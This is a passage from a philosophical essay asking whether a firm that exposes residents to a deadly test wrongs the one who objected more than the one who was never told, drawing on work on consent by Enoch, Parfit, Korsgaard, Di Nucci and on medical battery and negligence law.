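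Dougherty himself thinks it takes more than autonomy to explain why a present refusal prevails over an earlier yes. If the other man acted on Alfred's earlier decision, Alfred would still be governing his own life, as he does when he keeps an old promise. Dougherty's explanation is that letting the present refusal prevail serves people well. They learn more as time passes, and a careless yes would do them great harm if they could never withdraw it. He describes a man deeply in love who tells his boyfriend to enter his home whenever he likes, and later the two become bitter enemies. The rule is also easy to follow, because asking what someone wants now is more reliable than trying to remember what she once said, and it leaves a wrongdoer less room to claim an honest mistake.

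The point about mistakes strengthens Ana's complaint, since the firm could dispute what Ben would have said but has her answer in writing. But "ask first" is also an easy rule to follow, and people need it for much the same reasons. Dougherty grants that his explanation needs a wider theory behind it, such as contractualism or the view that people should follow the rules with the best results. Either kind of theory would probably support both this rule and the rule against overriding an objection, so the firm would be accountable to Ben for not asking and to Ana for overriding her refusal.

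### What hypothetical consent can replace

The firm can claim in its defence that Ben would have agreed, but it cannot claim this about Ana. People accept such claims in medicine, where an emergency rule lets doctors treat a patient who cannot answer. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) starts with an unconscious patient who will die without a blood transfusion and who surely would have consented had she been awake.

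Enoch considers two objections to giving hypothetical consent any moral weight. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect unless somebody uses it, just as a thirsty man gets no relief from water that would have been here under other conditions. The second is that hypothetical consent adds no reason of its own. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live, and her wish to live is already a reason to give her the blood, so the doctor doesn't need to consider whether she would have agreed.

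He answers the second of these with a comparison from chemistry. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have had the same effect in a living thing, the substance's solubility explains that effect better than its particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have agreed to the transfusion because she feared death, felt a duty to her family, or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whatever her reason would have been, and impermissible if she would have refused, then what matters is that she would have agreed.

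To deal with the thirsty man, Enoch asks what actual consent is for. He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy: nonalienation, which is roughly living in line with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the last say. Suppose that the unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions. Giving her blood violates one of her deepest commitments, even if she never wakes to learn of it, and a card in her purse refusing blood would only make this plainer. Another patient would have refused only because he is afraid of needles, a fear he would like to be rid of. Enoch thinks that doctors may give him the blood while he is unconscious. What someone would agree to can therefore partly substitute for actual consent when nonalienation is at stake.

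Hypothetical consent cannot substitute for sovereignty, a person's authority to decide matters that are his own. Enoch's daughter sometimes keeps the salt from him at dinner because she worries about his health. Having salt isn't one of his deep commitments, but if he insists and she still refuses to pass it, she violates his autonomy, because what goes on his food is for him to decide. She can't justify her refusal by saying that he would have agreed with her under better conditions.

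Enoch only partly accepts the common claim that hypothetical consent never stands up against an actual refusal. He thinks it holds for sex, where a refusal counts regardless of what the person would have agreed to, and he finds it almost as clear for political authority. He is unsure about a conscious patient who refuses blood only out of fear of needles. He also describes a man about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unstable. Nobody nearby speaks his language, so a bystander holds him back to save him, despite his protests. Perhaps the agreement the man would give if he understood is enough to justify this. Ana's case differs from his because she has the figure and the test does not benefit her.

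Suppose the firm is testing a weapon and Ana and Ben are both lifelong pacifists. The test goes against Ben's deep commitments as much as Ana's, whether or not he wrote a letter, so nonalienation does not distinguish their complaints. If neither has any strong conviction and both simply dislike the risk, nonalienation is barely relevant. In both cases, only sovereignty could make their complaints differ. Enoch writes that the salt is something over which he should have the last say "at least after having asserted" his autonomy, which suggests that claiming the last say strengthens the complaint of someone who is denied it.

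But Ben has a claim to the last say too. Enoch thinks that sovereignty matters less, or differently, for unconscious patients, but Ben was awake in his kitchen and able to read. Enoch's own political example also supports Ben's claim. If a dictator governed in perfect accord with his subjects' deepest commitments but gave them no say, they would be missing something whether or not any of them had protested. In later work, Enoch writes that the more control a person has over her life, the more autonomous it is, and Ana and Ben had equally little control over the test. Enoch also mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's case of an absent colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked but resents anyone who takes it without asking. Ben may likewise be willing to accept a risk to his safety if asked, but resent having it imposed on him without being asked.

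The firm's defence therefore works at best if Ben would have accepted the risk and the firm really could not reach him. Hypothetical consent can explain why Ana's case is worse than that of a neighbour who would have agreed, but not why it is worse than that of a neighbour who would have objected as she did.

### Permissions that last until someone objects

The ear and transfusion cases involve acts that ordinarily require consent. But many everyday acts are allowed by convention or by the relationship until the other person objects. Someone may reach for a date's hand or rub a crying friend's back without asking. Dougherty notes that a friend may borrow a pen that its owner has left lying around. The friend may not borrow it if the owner has said that nobody is to touch it.

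Some risks work like this too. Suppose a host has a large, good-natured dog with a 1 in 100,000 chance of biting any given guest during an evening. He does nothing wrong by letting it wander about the room. If one guest asks him to shut it in the kitchen and he ignores her, he treats her badly, though her chance of being bitten is the same as before. Another guest who would have preferred it shut away but hasn't noticed it under the table has no complaint, or only a slight one. This case supports Ana's side better than any about ears or lawns. The host had done nothing wrong until the first guest spoke, so her objection doesn't merely make an existing wrong worse.

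That holds only if people may impose the risk without asking. No convention allows a firm to expose its neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death until they object. The firm was already wronging Ben, who had not objected, so Ana's letter could not turn a permitted act into a wrong one. Such a permission also assumes that people are able to object. The guest can look under the table, and someone on a date can move her hand away, but Ben could not object to a test he had not heard of. The convention is also a weaker justification when objecting is difficult, as it would be for a resident who works for the firm.

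So an objection can matter most where the risk is small and familiar. Such risks are very common, and include those from driving past someone's house or cooking next door to her. For serious risks that require consent from the start, this argument gives Ana no advantage over Ben, and any argument in her favor has to rely on the duty to comply with people's decisions.

### Fear

Only people who know about a risk can fear it. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks why a society should not let people do as they like to one another provided that they pay full compensation afterwards. Part of his answer is that if anyone were free to break other people's arms and pay for it, people would live in fear even if they were sure of getting the money. Paying the victims would also do nothing for people who had been afraid but escaped injury.

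Nozick is concerned with what happens when people know that a whole kind of act is allowed. This concern does not single out those who object to one instance of it. If everyone in town knows that firms may run such tests, Ben can fear the next one without having heard about this evening's. People who fear a particular test do so because they know about it, whatever answer they gave. The resident who left her letter in a drawer and the one who signed may both lie awake, while Ana in the matched case is calm.

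Dougherty rejects a similar explanation of his own cases, that the acts are wrong because it is awful to feel one's will overridden. Someone might explain the wrong of piercing Alfred's ear this way, but walking across Bethany's lawn is wrong even if she is away and never sees it. A firm that terrifies Ana treats her worse than it treats Ben, but the difference would be just as large if she had been terrified and had not objected.

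### An objection as evidence

The firm knows that exposing Ana goes against her wishes, but it can only estimate how likely Ben would be to refuse. Suppose that 30 per cent of residents would refuse the test if the firm told them about it, and that the firm has no other information about Ben. Then the probability that exposing him goes against what he would choose is 0.3, compared with 1 for Ana.

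How much this matters depends on how bad it is to expose someone who would have agreed but whom nobody asked. Let *w* be the wrong of exposing a person who would refuse and *v* the wrong of exposing one who would accept. The expected wrong is then *w* for Ana and 0.3*w* + 0.7*v* for Ben, a difference of 0.7(*w* − *v*). For illustration, if *w* is 10 and *v* is 4, the expected wrong is 10 for Ana and 5.8 for Ben. If not asking is just as bad whatever the answer would have been, *v* equals *w* and the difference is zero. The argument therefore works only for someone who already thinks that exposing a willing person is less bad.

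The difference also disappears once the firm learns that Ben would refuse. If it has heard of his standing objection to such risks, the probability that he would refuse rises from 0.3 towards 1. The evidence argument therefore depends on uncertainty about what people want and gives no weight to the act of refusing. It cannot explain why Ana's case would be worse than Ben's if the firm could confidently predict his refusal.

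The argument looks weaker still for the town as a whole. Suppose that Ana is the only one of the 1,000 residents who hears about the test. The firm's own figure of 30 per cent implies that about 299 other people would refuse if they knew. The firm can hardly claim to be uncertain whether it is overriding people's wishes, even though it doesn't know which people would refuse.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a similar contrast between two groups of 1,000 people exposed to pollution. Substance A gives five people in the first group a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. Substance B raises the number of leukaemia cases in the second group from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which of the 15 patients would have stayed healthy without it. Societies spend far more on saving people they can identify. Hansson thinks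 this is not easy to defend when the amount of suffering seems to be the same. It would be similarly difficult to defend a firm that apologised to Ana and gave no thought to the other 299.

### Whether one objection can stop a project

Even if ignoring a refusal is an additional wrong, that doesn't mean the firm must stop whenever somebody objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that informed consent in medicine gives one non-expert a veto over some interventions, even when many others disagree. But a veto for Ana would bind the whole town.

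Vetoes would block almost any large project. If each of 1,000 residents independently has a 1 in 100 chance of objecting, the probability that nobody objects is about 1 in 23,000. Hansson extends the problem to everyday life. If imposing a risk required actual consent, any resident could forbid the others to drive in town, and any of them could forbid him to heat his house with coal, because the smoke endangers their health. The result would be what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, has discussed the veto problem in connection with AI.

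If the firm needed actual consent, Ben's lack of consent would block the test too. If only an objection could block a project, the rule would favour Ana, but a single letter could then stop a hospital from being built. Under either rule, the firm would first have to work out who counts as a neighbour, and unlike a hospital, which knows its patients, a firm often cannot list everyone its smoke might reach. A vote on a finished plan also gives people no part in drawing up the alternatives, even though a different site might have met Ana's objection.

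Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, concludes that technology needs a more extensive procedure than medicine does, but one that gives each individual less power to decide. Her reason is that patients seldom question the aim of their treatment, because nearly everyone values health, whereas people do question the aims of technology. Opponents of a new generation of mobile phone antennas, for example, complained that the old ones were good enough for messages and that the new ones served only luxury. Someone who objects in this way thinks the project is not worth its risks, so she wants more than an exemption for herself. She needs a chance to argue her case before the plans are final.

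Hansson's alternative to a veto starts from everyone's presumptive right not to be put at risk by others. Others may override this right if the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk.

Road traffic probably meets this condition in many places. Ana bears some risk from her neighbours' cars and they bear some from hers, and all of them depend on deliveries and ambulances. If she objects to Ben's driving, he may still drive. The firm's test fails the condition even before anyone objects, because the residents carry the whole risk for somebody else's profit. Hansson describes a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic benefits to the population exceed the total health risk. The people living nearby bear all of the risk and get a much smaller share of the benefits. Someone who only compares the totals will approve of the industry, even though it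 may well not work to each neighbour's advantage.

Suppose the firm builds a flood barrier instead of running its test. The work gives each resident a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but the barrier removes a 4 in 10,000 chance of drowning for the typical resident, so her overall risk of death falls by 3 in 10,000. If the firm shares the risks and benefits fairly, Ana cannot stop it merely by refusing. But she may write that she lives on the hill, which never floods. She would then bear the risk without the benefit, and the firm would have to change the plan, compensate her or show that she gains in some other way. If Ben also lives on the hill, his claim is as good as hers, but the firm may never learn of it.

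Objections are useful in this way even when they do not decide the matter. Munthe (1997, in Swedish) recalls his earlier argument that "not in my backyard" protests are rational and improve the quality of decisions, so decision-makers should take them seriously. A firm that files Ana's letter without considering it may miss a mistake in its plans, and that also fails Ben and everyone else on the hill.

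The case is harder if Ana lives by the river, gains from the barrier by any ordinary measure, and still refuses. Perhaps she would rather accept the risk from the river than live beside the works. Hansson's condition refers to her advantage, and if other people judge what that is, they overrule her about her own good as well as about the risk. This is a reason against denying her a veto, and it does not apply in the same way to Ben if he would have welcomed the barrier.

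Ana may also have a complaint even if the firm is right to build. Healey distinguishes whether an act wrongs a particular person from whether it is permissible overall. He imagines two surgeons who have consensual sex when they should be in the operating theatre saving a patient's life. Neither wrongs the other, yet what they do is impermissible. The reverse also seems possible, so building the barrier could be permissible overall and still wrong Ana. In that case the firm owes her an answer that addresses her reasons, and a serious search for a safer design before it goes ahead. It owes Ben the same search but not an answer, because he has not put an objection to the firm.

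## Reasons to think that exposing the unaware is worse

Ben never objected because he didn't know there was anything to object to. On the arguments for Ana's side, this makes his complaint weaker than hers, since he made no decision for the firm to override. But his ignorance also put him at a disadvantage, because he had no reason to pack a bag, ring a lawyer or warn his neighbours, as Ana could have done if there had been time.

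### What people can do once they know

Suppose that residents can leave town before the test, and that 400 of the 1,000 would leave if the firm told them about it. Then 600 people would face the 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and the expected number of deaths would be 0.06. If the firm says nothing, everybody stays and the expected number is 0.1. Its silence therefore adds 0.04 expected deaths per test, or on average one death every 25 tests.

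Leaving is also dangerous. If the drive out of town and back carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death, the 400 people who leave face a total of 0.0004 expected deaths from the drive, a hundredth of what they avoid. Some of those who stay can also protect themselves. If 200 of them spend the evening in a cellar that halves the risk, expected deaths fall by another 0.01, to 0.05. If residents, once they know, also have a 1 in 5 chance of persuading the council to stop the test, expected deaths fall to 0.04.

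Other protections work after the event. Insurance that paid £100,000 for a death from the test would cost each resident about £10 at a fair price. A resident who falls ill years later can sue only if she connects the illness to the test, and people who learn late that an AI incident affected them may have the same difficulty.

These sums compare only the deaths in a town that the firm tells and a town that it doesn't, so they cannot show that ignorance makes an exposure worse when the risk is the same. Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, looks for a difference that remains when the harm is equal. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint knows that she is doing what the robber wants, and she may resist if she gets the chance. Someone who gives money to a con artist for a new church roof doesn't think of resisting. Mahon cites Jovan Babić, who says that a victim of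 violence can counterattack, flee or hide, and Seana Shiffrin, who says that a victim of fraud cannot respond to the crime "in real time". Shiffrin also notes that threats often cause fear and a painful sense of powerlessness, while fraud may cause humiliation later.

Ben can't resist the test, just as the donor can't resist the con artist. But Mahon's argument also relies on the fact that deceived people often help their deceivers. He imagines an agent who lands in Berlin and hands her bags to people she takes for colleagues, who are in fact there to ambush her. Ben doesn't help the firm in this way. He would have if the firm had told him that a filter in his kitchen was for dust and he had changed it every week, supplying the firm with measurements.

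Mahon grants that force which leaves the victim no options, as in a kidnapping, seems similar to deception, but he still thinks it matters that the victim may know what is happening. When the test reaches every room in town, Ana is in much the same position as a kidnapping victim. She can't escape the test or fight back, so knowing about it doesn't make her any safer than Ben.

### When knowing would not help

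The firm can reply that when nobody can avoid the risk, knowing about it only adds dread. If Ben's letter had reached him on the morning of the test, it would not have changed his chance of death, and he might have lost a night's sleep. Warning a whole town would cause a lot of misery without making anyone safer.

This reply defeats the self-protection argument in cases where people really can do nothing, but such cases are rarer than a firm might suppose. Someone who can't escape a risk may still want to make a will, buy insurance or tell her sister not to visit that evening. She can also campaign against the next test. An astronomer who sees a meteor that nobody can deflect may have a reason to say nothing, but the firm can't claim the same reason, because the test is unavoidable only while the firm refuses to call it off.

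The reply also assumes that people would rather not know. Some would, and a resident might ask the firm never to tell her about risks below 1 in 1,000,000. The firm would then respect her wishes by not telling her about them. Without such a request, the firm is guessing what people want, and it has an interest in concluding that they prefer ignorance.

Sometimes knowing about a risk gives people little protection even when they can escape it. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue this about social robots, which set off people's instinctive responses to other living things. They cite a robot that used a script suited to people's cultural background and got them to help it for nearly 30 per cent longer. People also form attachments to film characters they know are invented, so telling someone how a robot works may not free her from its influence. If that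 is right, an informed user who stays with the robot may be hardly better protected than an uninformed one. But an informed user can still decide to keep away from the robot, while an uninformed user knows of no reason to.

### Whether the person could have said yes or no

Even where a warning would save nobody, Ben may have lost something important in itself, the chance to agree or refuse. Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity offers a way to argue for this. It requires people to treat one another always as ends and never merely as means. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. Kant says the lender "cannot possibly assent" to this treatment.

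Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes "cannot assent" strictly, to mean more than that the lender would mind. A thief who steals something its owner was about to give him has still used the owner as a mere means, even if the owner isn't annoyed. The lender can't assent to the false promise because he doesn't know what the borrower is really offering. If he finds out and hands over the money anyway, he is making a gift or pretending to accept the promise, rather than accepting it. Korsgaard concludes that people can assent only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. An action fails her test if its nature and success depend on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness.

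Like deception, coercion fails this test. An owner who could stop a robber but chose not to would in a sense be giving his property away, so robbery depends on the owner's powerlessness. Korsgaard calls coercion and deception the most fundamental forms of wrongdoing to others. In a note in another essay, which Mahon quotes, she says that lies are arguably the deeper violation because a liar uses his victim's own reason. But the firm has not lied to Ben. Parfit (2002) points out in *What We Could Rationally Will* that people who don't tell others what they propose to do may not be deceiving them.

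On Korsgaard's account, a person can assent to something only if they have both knowledge of it and power over it. In the matched case, Ana knew about the test but had no power over it, and Ben had neither knowledge nor power, so Ana was no more able to assent than Ben was. On this account, then, Ben's lack of knowledge doesn't show that the firm treated him worse.

Onora O'Neill defends a similar reading of Kant in *Between consenting adults* (2012), first published in 1985. Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, quotes her as saying that coercion may be "brutally plain" and still deny its victims the choice between consent and dissent. O'Neill adds that anyone who presses on after others have actively dissented undercuts their chance to refuse. The firm does this when it reads Ana's letter and then starts the machine.

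One version of the test does make Ben's case worse. Japa Pallikkathayil takes "possible consent" to require only that people have an opportunity to say yes or no, whether or not anyone heeds their answer. If the firm wrote to Ana but never to Ben, it meets this requirement for her but not for him. But Kahn points out that a murderer would also pass this test if he asked his victim's permission, was refused and shot him anyway. Kahn doubts that anybody holds this version, and O'Neill clearly does not.

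O'Neill applies her test only to a person's fundamental intentions, because nobody can obtain consent to every aspect of what he does. Kahn thinks this restriction lets her allow the small deceptions involved in a surprise party. In the town, the test therefore applies to what the firm fundamentally intends rather than to what Ben knows. Suppose a firm plans to go ahead only if everyone agrees, but mistakes another resident's "yes" for Ben's. It planned to give Ben a say, although he never got to use it. A firm that plans to ignore every refusal denies both Ana and Ben a say. A plan that depends on keeping residents unaware also fails the test, because it would collapse if they knew and had the power to stop it.

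### Parfit's objections to the test

Parfit argues that it may be right to treat people in ways to which they cannot possibly consent. In his case *Deadly Knowledge*, a woman asks an acquaintance whether Grey is a murderer. He is, and if she learns this she will be unable to hide it from Grey, who will kill her to protect himself. The acquaintance can save her only by lying. She can't consent to the lie, because asking for her consent would give the truth away. Parfit calls this a merely technical problem, since she could agree to the lie if she were able to erase her memory of the conversation afterwards. He compares the lie to life-saving surgery on an unconscious patient who would have agreed to it.

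One of Mahon's own examples counts against his claim that deception, unlike coercion, is always wrong. Mahon thinks everyone can agree that others may use force on them if they threaten innocent people, but nobody can agree to be deceived, even in general, because that would destroy the trust deception depends on. In his example, taken from Joseph Betz, the police may kill a fugitive murderer who fights back but may not lure him out with a false promise not to prosecute him. Yet the fugitive might well prefer being lied to over being killed. Some hostage negotiators also argue against lying because negotiations work better when people trust them, but that argument is about results, not about whether the lie wrongs the fugitive.

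Even if people cannot consent to being lied to, they can agree to bear risks that they will not hear about. The resident who asked the firm not to bother her with tiny risks did this. Consent can therefore sometimes cover exposing people to risks they are unaware of.

Parfit considers two principles that might explain the appeal of possible consent. Under the Choice-Giving Principle, it is wrong to deny people the opportunity to choose how others treat them. He thinks this principle is too permissive in one way, because nobody can give or deny that opportunity to people who are out of reach. If the firm couldn't reach Ben, exposing him would not breach the principle, even if the firm knew that he would refuse. Overriding Ana would breach it, so the principle can make her case the worse one. Under the Veto Principle, it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they do not consent, or would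 not consent if they had the opportunity. On that principle, the firm wrongs Ana, and also wrongs Ben if he would have refused.

He rejects both principles because they forbid too much. In *Earthquake*, rescuers can save either a stranger's life or another person's leg, and they may save the stranger without asking the person who will lose the leg. He instead defends the Rational Consent Principle, on which it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to if they knew all the relevant facts. Ben's ignorance then makes no difference. If the facts give residents sufficient reason to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for the firm's profit, they do so for both Ana and Ben, and if they don't, the firm wrongs both.

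*The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes a later wording from chapter 8 of Parfit's *On What Matters*. In that wording, the question is whether people would have sufficient reasons to consent if their answer decided what happened. The post also quotes a version of the objection Enoch answered, that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons behind it. Here those reasons are the chance of death and the lack of any benefit, which are the same for Ana and Ben.

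Parfit accepts that actual consent is often important, especially in sex. He therefore revises his principle to ask whether people could rationally have given unconditional consent in advance, meaning consent they could not later withdraw. Before anaesthetics existed, for example, patients could rationally agree that surgeons should ignore later pleas to stop.

The revised principle can distinguish Ana's case from Ben's, though Parfit doesn't discuss such a pair. The question is whether Ana could rationally agree beforehand to bear the risk even if she objected later, and whether Ben could rationally agree to bear it without hearing about it. Suppose that workers can't safely abandon a flood barrier once they have started it. A resident might rationally agree that they should finish it even if she later objects, but insist on being told when the dangerous work will take place so that she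 can keep away. She would then have a stronger complaint if the builders didn't tell her than if they overruled her late objection. It is hard to see why she would agree to be overruled or left uninformed in the case of the firm's profit-making test.

### When silence counts as agreement

The firm might point out that Ben never complained. Di Nucci, in *Consent ain't anything*, holds that a person consents if she has access to dissent and does not dissent, and that consent is neither a mental attitude nor an action. He discusses A. John Simmons's example of a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed to the change, provided that they were awake and heard him.

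A person has access to dissent only if she can read the notice, the institution has made a reasonable effort to inform her, and she has had a reasonable time to respond. If someone has hidden the opt-out form from her, her silence is not consent. Knowledge is not enough for consent, because a bride who says "yes" under threat of violence does not consent, even if she knows all the relevant facts.

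Di Nucci applies this strictly in a case about organ donation. Two women, Anna and Lena, read one evening that Austria has recently started to treat people as donors unless they opt out. Anna decides not to opt out, while Lena wants to read more first. They die in a car crash the next morning. If the newspapers reported the change only the day before the crash, Di Nucci thinks neither woman consented, even though Anna was in favour, because people had not had enough time to make an informed decision. By the same reasoning, Ben's silence doesn't permit the firm to expose him, even if he would gladly have accepted the risk.

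This removes an excuse for exposing Ben, but it doesn't make his case worse than Ana's, because her refusal doesn't permit the test either. It does distinguish Ben from the resident who put her letter in a drawer, who may have agreed by her silence, but only if the firm would have heeded an objection. A chairman who had already settled on Tuesday, whatever the board said, could hardly claim its silence as consent. Likewise, if the firm means to ignore all replies, it can't treat even that resident's silence as agreement.

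People sometimes consent to things they know nothing about. Di Nucci mentions the customer who lets a plumber mend her boiler without knowing what he will do to it. But she asked him to come, whereas Ben didn't invite the firm to do anything. The plumber will also normally check with her again before doing anything very complicated or costly.

It is harder to say how much effort to inform people is reasonable. Di Nucci observes that customers often ignore new terms from their bank or phone company, and he is willing to count their indifference as consent. A firm could exploit this by posting 1,000 dull leaflets and claiming the consent of the 900 people who threw them away. He allows the conditions for access to vary with context, so they could be stricter for a chance of death than for a phone contract. Even so, a notice might be good enough for people's silence to count as agreement and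 still protect them poorly, because a leaflet that nobody reads prevents none of the 0.04 expected deaths that result from telling people nothing.

### Why Ben does not know

So far Ben's ignorance has mostly been an accident of the post. His complaint changes a good deal if it has another cause.

Suppose first that the firm hides the test from Ben. It then wrongs him by concealing the danger as well as by exposing him to it. If residents could have left, the firm has also deliberately taken away their chance to do so. A firm that conceals a test often expects people to object, in which case it can't plead uncertainty about what they want. A nurse who hides a drug in a patient's food also relies on the patient's ignorance, though she may be trying to help him. If the firm hides the test for its own profit and people could have escaped, it seems to treat Ben worse than it treats someone it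 warned and then overruled. If nobody could have escaped, the comparison is closer, because Ben can object to the secrecy, while the person who was warned can object that the firm overrode her refusal.

The case is very different if the firm doesn't know of the risk. Its engineers may believe the machine is harmless because nobody has ever seen it leak. The 400 residents who would have left lose as much protection as if the firm had lied to them, and expected deaths are just as high. But the firm has not kept anything from Ben or ignored anything he might have said about the danger. If a day of measurements would have revealed the leak, the firm was careless, and if it skipped the measurements to avoid having anything to report, it came close to concealing the risk. If no reasonable check would have found the leak, exposing Ben is much less bad than knowingly overriding Ana's objection. Once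 the firm finds out, it should tell Ben, since he may still be able to see a doctor or make a claim.

Information can also be public without reaching the people who need it. If the post loses 2% of letters, a firm that writes to 1,000 residents should expect about 20 to hear nothing. It doesn't know which 20, but it can ask everyone to reply and knock on the doors of those who don't. A firm that does this has made a serious effort, and if Ben is still unaware, that is mostly bad luck. His complaint is then about the exposure rather than his ignorance, and Ana's is at least as strong. But a firm that relies on a notice in an engineering journal that nobody in town reads is not far from hiding the test.

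Finally, Ben may have read the letter and taken it for a hoax. If 100 of the 400 people who would have left make this mistake, the letters prevent 0.03 expected deaths rather than 0.04. If the firm has sent false alarms before, or its spokesman has laughed at rumours about the test, the firm is partly to blame for their disbelief. Otherwise Ben has had the same warning as Ana and the same opportunity to refuse or leave, so he can hardly complain that the firm did not tell him about the risk.

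The silence of a resident who thinks the firm's warning letter is a hoax is harder to interpret. Di Nucci thinks that people who carelessly share photographs more widely than they intended have normally consented to the wider sharing, if someone had told them how it worked. By analogy, a resident who carelessly dismisses a clear warning might have consented to the test. That seems too harsh when the test may kill them, and a firm that knows many people think its letter is a hoax should at least send someone to explain.

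### A puzzle about telling people

Suppose that overriding Ana is worse than exposing Ben, and that the firm has not yet told Ben about the risk but intends to go ahead whatever he says. If it tells him now, he will refuse, and the firm will then override a known objection. So unless it cancels the test, the firm would apparently do less wrong by keeping quiet, which is an awkward conclusion.

The obvious reply is that the firm commits a separate wrong if it deliberately conceals the risk. Whether this solves the puzzle depends on how serious that wrong is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposing an unaware person who would refuse counts as 7 and overriding an objection counts as 10. If concealment adds 5, silence totals 12 and telling Ben totals 10, so the firm does better to tell him. If concealment adds only 2, silence totals 9 and the puzzle remains. The reply also risks double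 counting, since part of the 7 may already be for leaving Ben uninformed.

The numbers probably shouldn't stay fixed, though. A firm that keeps quiet to avoid a refusal must expect one, much as it would if it had heard Ben's standing objection, so the 7 should rise towards 10 even before we add anything for concealment. So strategic silence is a poor way to avoid wrongdoing. People who think that the act of refusing places a separate demand on the firm will not accept that the gap closes completely. They need concealment to close the rest of the gap, and I don't think the argument guarantees that it will.

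Another reply is to judge the firm's conduct as a whole. The firm can tell Ben about the risk and stop if he refuses, so silence seems better only if we assume that it will go ahead regardless. A man who invites a friend to dinner and then refuses to open the door treats her worse than if he had never invited her, but that is a reason to open the door rather than to stop inviting people. Likewise, if the firm tells Ben and then ignores his refusal, it can't blame its honesty for that wrong. This reply doesn't help an official who can't stop the test and must decide whether to make the firm send letters.

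The most useful reply for the official is that disclosure gives people ways to avoid the risk. If 400 residents would leave, the letters prevent 0.04 expected deaths even if the firm ignores every objection from those who stay. The firm might also change its mind when it sees how many people have refused. If asked, Ben would probably choose to hear about the test, even knowing that the firm might overrule him. So telling him may give him a stronger complaint and still leave him better off. The puzzle arises partly from assuming that the right choice is the one that leaves people with the weaker complaint.

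This reply fails if nobody can leave, no objection will change the firm's decision and nobody can use the information afterwards. If overriding an objection is worse than exposing someone unaware, telling Ben in such a case may leave him with one more complaint and no benefit. But the firm is a poor judge of whether it is in such a case, because concluding that it is would save it trouble. A general rule of disclosure would protect people against mistakes that suit the firm, though some of the letters would be useless.

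People who think that exposing Ben is worse face the opposite difficulty. They seem to imply that the firm treats him better if it sends him a letter and then ignores his reply. That is true if he still has time to leave town, because he may leave. If he can't, he gains only an accurate idea of what the firm is doing to him. Some people would value that for its own sake, but it is a small benefit compared with the harm of having their refusal ignored.

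## How law, medicine and research ethics treat the two

A doctor who expects a patient to refuse treatment can ask the patient or say nothing, which is much the same choice the firm has. Over many decades, courts and regulators have made rules about both. These rules are some evidence about Ana and Ben, since judges hear two sides of real disputes and have to give reasons. But courts also need rules that deter bad conduct, don't cost too much to apply, and can be proven to have been broken. A written refusal is easier to prove than the answer somebody would have given. A rule could therefore protect Ana better than Ben even if its makers thought the firm wronged them equally.

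### Battery and negligence

Battery and negligence are civil wrongs, which means the victim can sue. Battery is intentionally touching someone in a harmful or offensive way without her consent, and negligence is injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. A doctor who treats a competent patient without any consent commits battery. If the patient agreed to the treatment but the doctor didn't properly explain its risks, courts usually treat the failure as negligence.

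A standard explanation of this division comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972). Ralph Cobbs's surgeon described his ulcer operation but none of its risks, which included a roughly 5 per cent chance of injury to the spleen. Cobbs suffered this injury and lost his spleen, then lost half his stomach after further complications. A jury awarded him $23,800 against the surgeon, but the court ordered a new trial because there was too little evidence that the surgeon had operated carelessly, and the jury might have relied on that ground. The court added that the failure to warn should be treated as negligence, since Cobbs had agreed to the operation the surgeon performed. It reserved battery for doctors who perform an operation to which the patient has not consented.

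A patient who sues for battery has to show only that the doctor intentionally touched her without her consent. She needn't prove that the treatment injured her or that she would have refused it. If she sues for negligence, she must show that the doctor should have told her about a risk and did not, that the risk came about and injured her, and that a proper warning would have led to a decision against the treatment.

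In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered which risks a doctor has to disclose. A 19-year-old FBI clerk had spinal surgery for back pain. His surgeon didn't tell him that about 1 per cent of such operations lead to paralysis, partly because he thought the news might put patients off surgery they needed. The day after the operation, the clerk fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Most American courts at the time judged disclosure by what doctors customarily told patients. The court instead adopted the reasonable-patient standard, which requires doctors to disclose the risks a reasonable patient would consider significant, and sent the case back for a jury to decide.

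The same court held that if an undisclosed risk never comes about, the doctor's silence, "however unpardonable, is legally without consequence". If a surgeon conceals a 1 per cent risk from 100 patients, on average only one of them can sue, though he treated all 100 the same way. Negligence law exists to compensate people for injuries, so it can't measure how badly the firm treats Ana or Ben if nobody dies.

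A doctor can commit battery against a patient who has refused nothing. The Supreme Court of California gave examples. One woman agreed to exploratory surgery, and the surgeon removed her breast. Another agreed to a hernia operation, during which the doctor also took out both ovaries. These patients didn't know what the surgeons were going to do, so they had no chance to object. The fact that battery is easier to prove and can bring punitive damages therefore doesn't by itself show that courts consider it worse to override people than to leave them uninformed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise counts it as a gross violation of informed consent if a surgeon takes advantage of a patient's anaesthesia to try out an experimental procedure.

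Battery therefore covers both the patient who said no and the patient whom nobody asked, while negligence covers a patient like Cobbs, who agreed to the operation but did not know of one of its risks. Ben agreed to nothing, so by analogy his case belongs under battery with Ana's. The analogy is loose, since exposing someone to a chance of harm need not involve touching her, but it still means that the contrast between battery and negligence is no reason to rank Ana's case above his.

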